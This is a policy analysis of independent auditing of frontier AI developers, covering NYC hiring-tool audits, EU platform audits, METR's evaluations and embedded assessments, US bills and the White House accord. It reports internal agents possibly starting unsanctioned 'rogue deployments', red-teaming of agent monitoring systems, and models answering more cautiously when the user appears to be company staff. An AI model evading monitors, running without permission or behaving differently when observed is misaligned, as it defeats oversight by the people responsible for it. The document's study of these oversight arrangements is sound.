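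Auditors may work harder when they know that someone is testing them. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest hiding proficiency tests in routine work where possible. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this since 2015 by submitting mock cases to its own analysts. An AI authority would struggle to invent a whole frontier developer for a mock audit, but it could hide smaller tests inside a real one. If Tessel's specialists were grading 2,000 model answers for dangerous content, the authority could secretly add 50 answers that other experts had already graded. This would test the specialists' grading, but not whether Tessel could find a danger that nobody had thought to include.

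Provisional status would let auditors start before all this evidence exists. Kalkar and colleagues propose first designating IVOs based on what an overseer can verify now, such as staff expertise and documented quality controls. As researchers validated methods, auditors would have to use them to keep their designation. In the meantime, auditors would have to disclose when no reliable method existed, and could report that the evidence was insufficient.

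A mandatory scheme needs a rule for cases where an auditor reports insufficient evidence. If the authority treated these cases as passes, a developer could gain by withholding records or choosing a model design nobody knew how to test. If it refused a certificate in every such case, it might block all frontier models for years. It could instead grant a short-term certificate for limited uses, such as access for a few hundred monitored customers, and widen it only when better evidence arrived. Provisional accreditation should also expire on a date set in the statute, because auditors with permanent provisional status would have little reason to pay for validation.

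## Audits of AI systems carried out so far

Outside organisations have audited hiring software, social networks and frontier AI models. Laws require some of these audits, and AI companies volunteered for the rest. None of these arrangements lets an auditor take a product off the market.

| Audit | Who chose the auditor | Who paid | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools, New York City | Employer or software supplier | Employer or supplier | Data on how the tool treated candidates | Employer posts a summary |
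| Large online platforms, EU | Platform | Platform | Legal right to relevant data and premises | Platform publishes, and may remove confidential parts |
| METR's pilot with four AI developers, early 2026 | Developers agreed to take part | METR took no fee | Internal models and non-public information | METR, but each developer could withdraw or redact |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic, late 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR took no fee, but Anthropic supplied tokens | Internal data and interviews | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |

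### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require companies to publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must also tell candidates about the tools.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can post the result and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

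For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because a tool is covered only if it largely replaces or guides human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell a lawbreaker from an employer that has no covered tool. An employer whose audit goes badly also has a reason to decide that its tool was never covered. An AI statute could close this gap by requiring every developer above a certain size to file either a certificate or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one.

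New York City did little to find out which employers were breaking Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed. The department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did little checking on its own initiative and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

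Complaints are a poor way to find violations of this kind, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software made the decision. People harmed by a frontier model may not know which model was involved either. An AI authority should therefore have the budget and the duty to look for uncertified systems itself.

### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must, for example, assess and reduce the risks that their recommendation algorithms create. Article 37 requires each company to hire an independent organisation to audit its compliance every year.

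The audit firm may not sell related consulting to the platform for 12 months before or after the audit. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The consulting ban lowers *R*, as a similar ban does for US company auditors. But the ten-year limit is long, and the platform can still replace a strict auditor after the first year.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Google and Meta hired EY, TikTok hired KPMG, X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, which specialises in auditing algorithms. The auditors reached a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion made the overall opinion negative. Many platforms received a negative opinion, but readers can't tell from that alone whether a platform failed one duty or a dozen. An AI authority should therefore publish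 findings for each requirement.

These auditors reported failures by clients who paid them. However, a negative opinion has fairly minor consequences for a platform. The platform must explain within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't, and only the European Commission can fine it. A developer that could lose the right to sell its main product would have a much stronger reason to punish its auditor.

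Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, before the Act became law, that platforms could capture auditors they chose and paid. The lawyer Daniel Holznagel later criticised the quality of the first audit reports. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most important ones. Some also accepted the platform's own definitions of vague legal terms. If a law requires a company to act "diligently" and the company defines diligence, the auditor only checks whether the company met its own standard. Whoever writes the criteria for an AI scheme therefore needs to define such terms before the first audit.

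The Act's rule on confidential material is worth copying. A platform may remove such material from the public report, but it must send the Commission the full version and explain what it removed.

### Voluntary tests of frontier models

METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, began evaluating frontier models when no comparable law covered them. It needs each developer's consent, and its access has varied widely.

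Testing through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, gives an evaluator the least access. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model did so well that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. When a model is too capable for the available tests to measure its limits, an auditor has to depend more on what the developer chooses to disclose.

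METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR warned at the time that its review methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game them.

METR (2026) later reviewed a February 2026 report by Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached its own conclusion about the risk in other ways, including by running its own tests. A certificate that recorded only a pass would have hidden the weakness of Anthropic's evidence, and the same poor method might then have supported a wrong conclusion about the next model.

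Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't think the agents could have made such deployments hard to shut down.

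The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Such withdrawals can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. For example, if five of ten developers have a serious flaw, an evaluator might find it in four of them. If two of those four withdraw, the public sees eight reports, of which two describe the flaw. Readers would conclude that a quarter of developers have the flaw, when half do.

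METR also disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR takes no fee, but *R* in the honesty condition can consist of future access as well as money, and a group that exists to study frontier models loses a great deal if a developer stops giving it access.

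### METR's study of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

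*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

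From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR access to its training metrics, staffing data and scores for unreleased models, but could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

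Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

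METR then publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that the review prompted this statement, since Anthropic had already written that it might meet the threshold imminently.

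Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove details that could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

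Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be useful to its rivals and could make an AI race more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The public evidence alone is compatible with a speed-up of either 1.4 or 2, which are on different sides of a factor-of-two threshold, so outsiders have to trust METR on whether Anthropic crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report. A certification law could make a subpoena unnecessary by requiring auditors to send the authority an unredacted copy.

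### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer to verify it. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised outside evaluators similar access, and both companies signed the White House accord later that month.

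Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. They argue that this lets evaluators examine dangers that no test of a finished model can reveal, such as an internal AI agent escaping the company's controls. Evaluators can also follow up unexpected findings, and the developer can keep its most sensitive files on its own premises.

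In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. METR reported in October that when a similar test began at OpenAI, the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

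METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had a harder time when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A legislature should settle access rights before an incident, because an investigator who has to negotiate them afterwards loses time while the developer controls the evidence.

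On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

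The Accenture arrangement is closer to an ordinary audit, and Kalkar and colleagues cite it as an example of an evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and help its clients adopt it. A critical report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. An AI statute that copied the US consulting ban could extend it to auditors that resell or promote a developer's models.

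Kalkar and colleagues also report that tensions over publication arose within weeks of the September announcements. Amodei had given evaluators a right to publish, but kept Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. He promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

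Chiodo's view is too strict, because developers would never show a model's weights or worst vulnerabilities to an evaluator who could publish anything. But nearly everything a developer knows about its own research counts as "proprietary". In METR's study, Anthropic let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion but withheld most of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right to redact, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a statement of whether each report's conclusions depend on what the developer removed. They leave the redactions to the developer, but a certification authority could read the full text and decide disputed ones itself.

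Critics also doubt that evaluators can stay independent of people they work beside every day. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, become friends with the staff over Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Unlike Boeing's authorized representatives, the evaluators would not be employed by the company they assess, but they would still work in its offices.

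Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to Anthropic from the start. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts free tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR. The strongest objection, which holds whatever anyone's motives, is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor.

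The US government uses the same method at nuclear plants, with fewer of these problems. Resident inspectors have offices at the plants, but they work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which moves them to other sites after several years. An AI authority could employ embedded evaluators itself, or hire METR and similar groups under contracts that developers cannot end.

Regular audits of several developers would need many more people than the audits done so far. METR has about 35 employees, and its study at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks to examine one question. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to report every quarter on at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls, and whether models behave as intended. If each area took 27 person-weeks a quarter, covering six developers would require about 37 full-time evaluators. Permanent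 teams might work faster because they wouldn't have to relearn the company's systems each time, but the estimate leaves out managers, biologists and everyone who assesses other dangers.

Testing a model from inside the company that built it may change how the model behaves. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The average effect was small, but an evaluator using a staff account could get a slightly flattering picture, which is another reason to repeat some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

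### Weighing audits done on a company's terms

A company that picks the auditor, the questions and the limits of access will tend to get a favourable report, so unfavourable findings usually deserve more weight than favourable ones. By this rule, the vulnerabilities METR found in Anthropic's monitoring are strong evidence, while METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low is weaker evidence.

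It isn't always obvious which findings will hurt a company. Amodei had already been warning that AI was speeding up AI research, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A report that the company was improving its models twice as fast supported that warning and could attract investors, although it contradicted the company's August risk report. METR's willingness to publish it is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic would tolerate a finding that delayed a product.

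The voluntary audits are good evidence that deep access is practical, although developers often argue that outsiders can't handle such sensitive material. Several developers have let small outside teams examine internal models and records, and within weeks those teams found problems that the companies had missed. Nobody knows how many problems the teams overlooked, but evaluators could estimate this if a developer planted flaws in its monitoring and told only a few people where they were.

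A mandatory scheme could also make staff less open with auditors. Anthropic's researchers spoke to METR when no certificate depended on their answers. If a bad answer could keep a model off the market, a developer might send lawyers to every interview and tell its staff to answer only what they are asked. An AI statute should let auditors interview staff without managers present, protect employees who volunteer damaging information, and penalise developers that withhold it.

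## Laws, bills and agreements on AI auditors compared

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, but it did not set up a scheme for approving the auditors. Under a measure adopted in September, California will designate and register auditors, but developers do not have to hire one. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits and set up a scheme for approving auditors. The European Union relies mainly on a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and the White House on a voluntary accord with six companies.

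| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Draft Great American AI Act | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, twice a year | Only for signatories, with exceptions | No |
| Who approves auditors? | No approval scheme | A state agency | A federal centre | Developer judges their qualifications | Nobody |
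| Who selects and pays them? | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer hires a licensed IVO | Developer | Developer |
| How is independence defined? | Auditor discloses conflicts of interest | No operational or management dependence, and no fee that depends on the result | Centre would set the rules | No dependence on the developer or control by it | Not defined |
| Who sees the results? | Developer and state officials; the public sees only part | SB 813 has no rule for individual audits | Centre; the public gets combined findings | EU AI Office | A committee of the company's board |
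| What follows a failure? | Possible fines for breaking the act | No penalty under SB 813 | Referral to the Attorney General or another agency | Possible fines for breaking the AI Act | Company should fix the problem |

None of these arrangements makes a model's release depend on an auditor's approval. The EU comes closest, because the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine the provider if it refuses.

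### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own framework

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. According to a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, which was considering California's own bill, the report must also describe any material departure from the act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain the methods used. The report must name the audit staff and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

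Because the developer writes the framework, it largely decides what the auditor will check. Suppose Halden promises in its framework to put 200 questions about biological weapons to each new model and to show the score to a senior manager. An auditor can confirm that Halden did both, but Halden may have complied even if 200 questions are far too few. The assessment of internal controls gives the auditor some grounds to object, since it covers whether the managers responsible for safety have real power.

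The signature is a small but useful safeguard. The *L* in the honesty condition usually falls on the audit firm, but a signature puts part of it on the signer, who can lose their career.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but no agreed set exists for frontier models. Until one does, each auditor will choose its own methods, and a developer can choose the auditor whose methods it prefers. Illinois could reduce this problem before 2028 by publishing the methods it will accept.

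### California: approved auditors but no compulsory audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 what an auditor must show to become an IVO and what would make it lose that status. AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out "covered" audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

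The ban applies only to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A group that only measures how well a model can hack would probably not need to register, because it isn't checking compliance.

The text of SB 813 on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site allows an IVO to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a company from openly paying for a favorable result, but it doesn't change *q* in the honesty condition, because Halden can still replace a strict auditor. The agency also has to "consider" whether an applicant meets the criteria for independence and expertise, which is weaker than a duty to reject one that doesn't.

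The agency must convene working groups to help it set those criteria. The law guarantees places for engineers from competing AI companies and for AI safety experts, while the agency consults consumer and labour groups "as appropriate". Engineers from rival companies may catch one another's self-serving suggestions, but they all have an interest in keeping audits cheap.

The first AI audits required by Illinois will probably be done by firms that no government has vetted for this work. Illinois requires audits from January 2028 but does not designate auditors itself. An Illinois developer could sensibly look for an auditor designated by California, but California's criteria are due that same month, and no auditor can apply until they exist.

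### How SB 813 lost its certificates

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. In March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the whole text with a plan for certifying AI. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and campaigns for it.

| Version | Who would approve auditors | What an audit or certificate would do for a developer in court | Power to charge auditors fees |
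|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Provide a defence to liability | No |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Create a presumption of reasonable care | Yes |
| January 2026 | A new commission | Nothing | Yes |
| July 2026 | An agency, using a new commission's criteria | Count as relevant evidence | No |
| Law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence | No |

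The March 2025 version would have created private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, similar to the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. Each would have submitted a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control, and would then have certified models against requirements it had written itself. It could also have withdrawn a certificate. The Attorney General would have designated each certifier for a renewable three-year term.

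In return, certified developers would have received legal protection. Suppose a medical assistant built on Halden 2 recommends a fatal dose and the patient's family sues Halden. Under the March version, Halden could have defended itself by showing that Halden 2 was certified at the time. Under the May version, the court would have presumed that Halden took reasonable care, and the family would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, the court can consider an audit, but the audit isn't conclusive.

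Legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for certification, but it also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If a certificate saved Halden $100 million in expected damages, Halden would have good reason to search hard for a lenient certifier. It was therefore reasonable to drop the protection from SB 813 while developers could choose their certifiers. But the bill now offers developers little in exchange for an audit, so demand will have to come from customers, insurers or other laws.

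LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the certificates or the legal protection. Under the revived bill, a new state commission would have designated IVOs and charged them fees, but by June the bill no longer included the fees.

By then the commission's main task was to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for developers that wanted to show they went well beyond it. The governor was to appoint nearly all of the members. Encode, an advocacy group, asked for that to change, and McNerney agreed to give each house of the legislature one appointment. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. The committee's analysis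 suggested adding staff or forming working groups of specialists.

In late August, days before the final votes, lawmakers removed the commission and both sets of standards and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The final law does include working groups. These changes meet much of the Chamber's objection, but the bill's published history does not show who asked for them. The Senate had passed the January version 31 to 7, and no senator voted against the final one.

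The last amendment, on 26 August, also changed the definition of a covered audit. Until then, the auditor would have assessed whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The auditor now assesses the company's controls for complying with state law. Accounting firms are well equipped for this work, which doesn't require testing the model.

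The loss of the fees affects the agency's independence, because the agency must now rely on the state budget to pay for designating and supervising auditors. A fee on IVOs would have been hard for small research groups to pay, but the law contains neither a levy on developers nor a minimum budget, so a future governor could weaken the scheme by leaving the posts unfilled.

### The draft federal bill

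The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from one Republican and one Democratic member of the House, proposes stricter audits than the other four arrangements. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the US government, a basis in statute and the power to license IVOs. The Center would set IVOs' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and could suspend or revoke their licences.

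Under this draft, a large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents, records and access to staff. The IVO would check compliance and whether the developer's framework was adequate, so it could tell Halden that 200 questions are too few.

Developers would still choose the IVO, so *q* would stay high. But the centre would receive and review the audit results, which would raise *p*, and a revoked licence would raise *L*. The US regulates company auditors in roughly this way, and studies of PCAOB inspections suggest that it can improve audits even when clients pay for them. However, reviewing reports is a weaker check than inspecting an auditor's files, and the centre would need the power and staff to do both.

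The public would see only combined findings. If the centre reported that two of six developers had inadequate security, customers would not know which two, and neither developer would lose any business. Combining findings works well for protecting secrets when there are hundreds of companies, but with six it mostly protects those with poor results. The centre could instead name the developer and withhold the technical details of the flaw.

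### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Providers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that they meet the act's requirements.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty from the missing evaluation when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

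The second exception is realistic, because there may be no suitable auditors to hire. But the developer sets the terms of its call for evaluators. If Halden offered a low fee, two weeks of access and no right to publish, good evaluators might stay away, and Halden could still record that it had looked for them. The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could prevent this by asking to see the terms and the names of everyone who applied.

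Under the code, signatories should also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, so that people the developer did not hire for the original tests can look for problems. This work is closer to academic security research than to an audit, but it doesn't depend on a client renewing a contract.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement of 29 September 2026, has six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", which here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.

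*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

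This arrangement is standard in banks and other large companies. Its best feature is that the auditor reports to directors as well as to the managers whose work it judges. But directors owe their duties to the company. If an auditor finds a flaw that would seriously harm people outside Halden but do little harm to the company itself, the directors could decide to leave it unfixed, and regulators and customers might never hear about it.

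The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

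| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor, set up its own safety monitoring team, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep all of these promises by signing a contract in December, and the public might still learn nothing about its models in 2027.

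The missing definition of independence could matter within weeks. Anthropic already works with METR and Accenture, and nothing in the accord stops it from naming either as its auditor, although Accenture also has a large business helping clients adopt Claude. Desai proposes that auditors disclose such relationships before they start and submit to an outside review of their quality. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could adopt both rules without waiting for Congress.

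### Objections from industry

Technology companies worry that each state will set its own rules. TechNet, a trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because a developer might face conflicting ideas of best practice. It pointed to Connecticut's SB 5, which provides for a pilot programme, and Ohio's HB 628, which provides for another version of IVOs. The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint about both California laws.

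California's laws impose little of this burden because they don't require any developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 also directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. The objection will be stronger when several states make audits compulsory. If five states each required a separate report on the same model, scarce specialists would repeat one another's work. States could avoid this by accepting one another's auditors, or Congress could pass a single national rule. OpenAI supported both California laws and also wants mandatory national requirements. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes Newsom calling for "robust, national regulations".

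A second complaint is that standards are premature. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, enforceable duties and clear standards before anyone relied on them. California's lawmakers had already removed audit requirements from several AI bills, including the state's 2025 law on frontier models. The Assembly committee concluded from the letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit.

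That conclusion is probably too generous to the trade groups. When SB 813 proposed such a framework, TechNet opposed it and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. Their position is consistent, because they would rather leave standards to established bodies in which thousands of experts take part. But those bodies take years to write standards, and few people will train as auditors until somebody needs audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, argued that a standing commission could revise its standards as the technology changed, whereas technical rules in a statute might be out of date before they took effect. Lawmakers deleted that commission, so California now has a way to approve auditors but no public body responsible for writing the tests.

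Desai reports that two private groups, the AICPA (the US accountants' professional body) and AIUC (a company that certifies AI agents), now offer a joint assessment that combines an ordinary audit of controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. This shows that some standards are ready for business software, but it is much weaker evidence that tests for catastrophic risks are ready, where few customers can tell a good audit from a bad one.

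### Objections from civil society

Critics outside industry worry that audits aimed at catastrophes will miss most of the harm AI does. The Illinois act concerns catastrophic risk, and the accord emphasises cyber, biological and chemical threats. Yet the outside checks that the Assembly committee describes as successes exposed ordinary discrimination. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, gave Black people higher risk scores even after accounting for their criminal records and later behaviour. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which the company later confirmed.

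A narrow law is easier to defend while auditors are scarce, because a missed catastrophe would do far more damage than a missed bias in one product. Discrimination also usually arises in a deployed product, so auditing a frontier developer would be a poor way to find it. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. Separate audits of hiring tools, medical software and chatbots would work better than a single audit of everything. In July 2026 California's legislature was considering linked bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would require yearly audits of companion chatbots and have the Attorney General set professional standards for the auditors. SB 813's definition of an AI system is broad enough for IVOs to take on such work.

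The objection to letting developers choose their own auditors is harder to answer. They do so in all five arrangements, and under the Illinois act and the accord no public body checks the auditor's competence beforehand. A legislature could let the developer reject a proposed auditor for a stated security reason instead of choosing one. This would address the reasonable concern that a developer won't open its most sensitive files to a firm it distrusts, and that a badly chosen auditor could leak them.

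Illinois could make the change with a short amendment. It will already be collecting money from large frontier developers to pay for its agency's work. If that levy also covered the audits, the agency could hire the auditors, set their fees and receive their reports first.

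## Proposed designs for a certification authority

If Illinois hired the auditors itself, one state agency would choose them, pay them and read their reports. Most proposals for a national authority divide these powers among several bodies, but the proposals differ on whether government, industry or a non-profit should hold each one. The division matters most when an auditor and a developer disagree just before a release. In December 2026, all these designs were still proposals.

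### A government agency that approves releases

*Check Before Launch*, by the centre-left US think tank Third Way, proposes the simplest design. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would determine whether a model was safe to release. The department already controls exports of advanced AI chips, so it has experience of stopping sales. CAISI would need more staff and equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes an enlarged version, "CAISI+", with its own high-security computing facilities.

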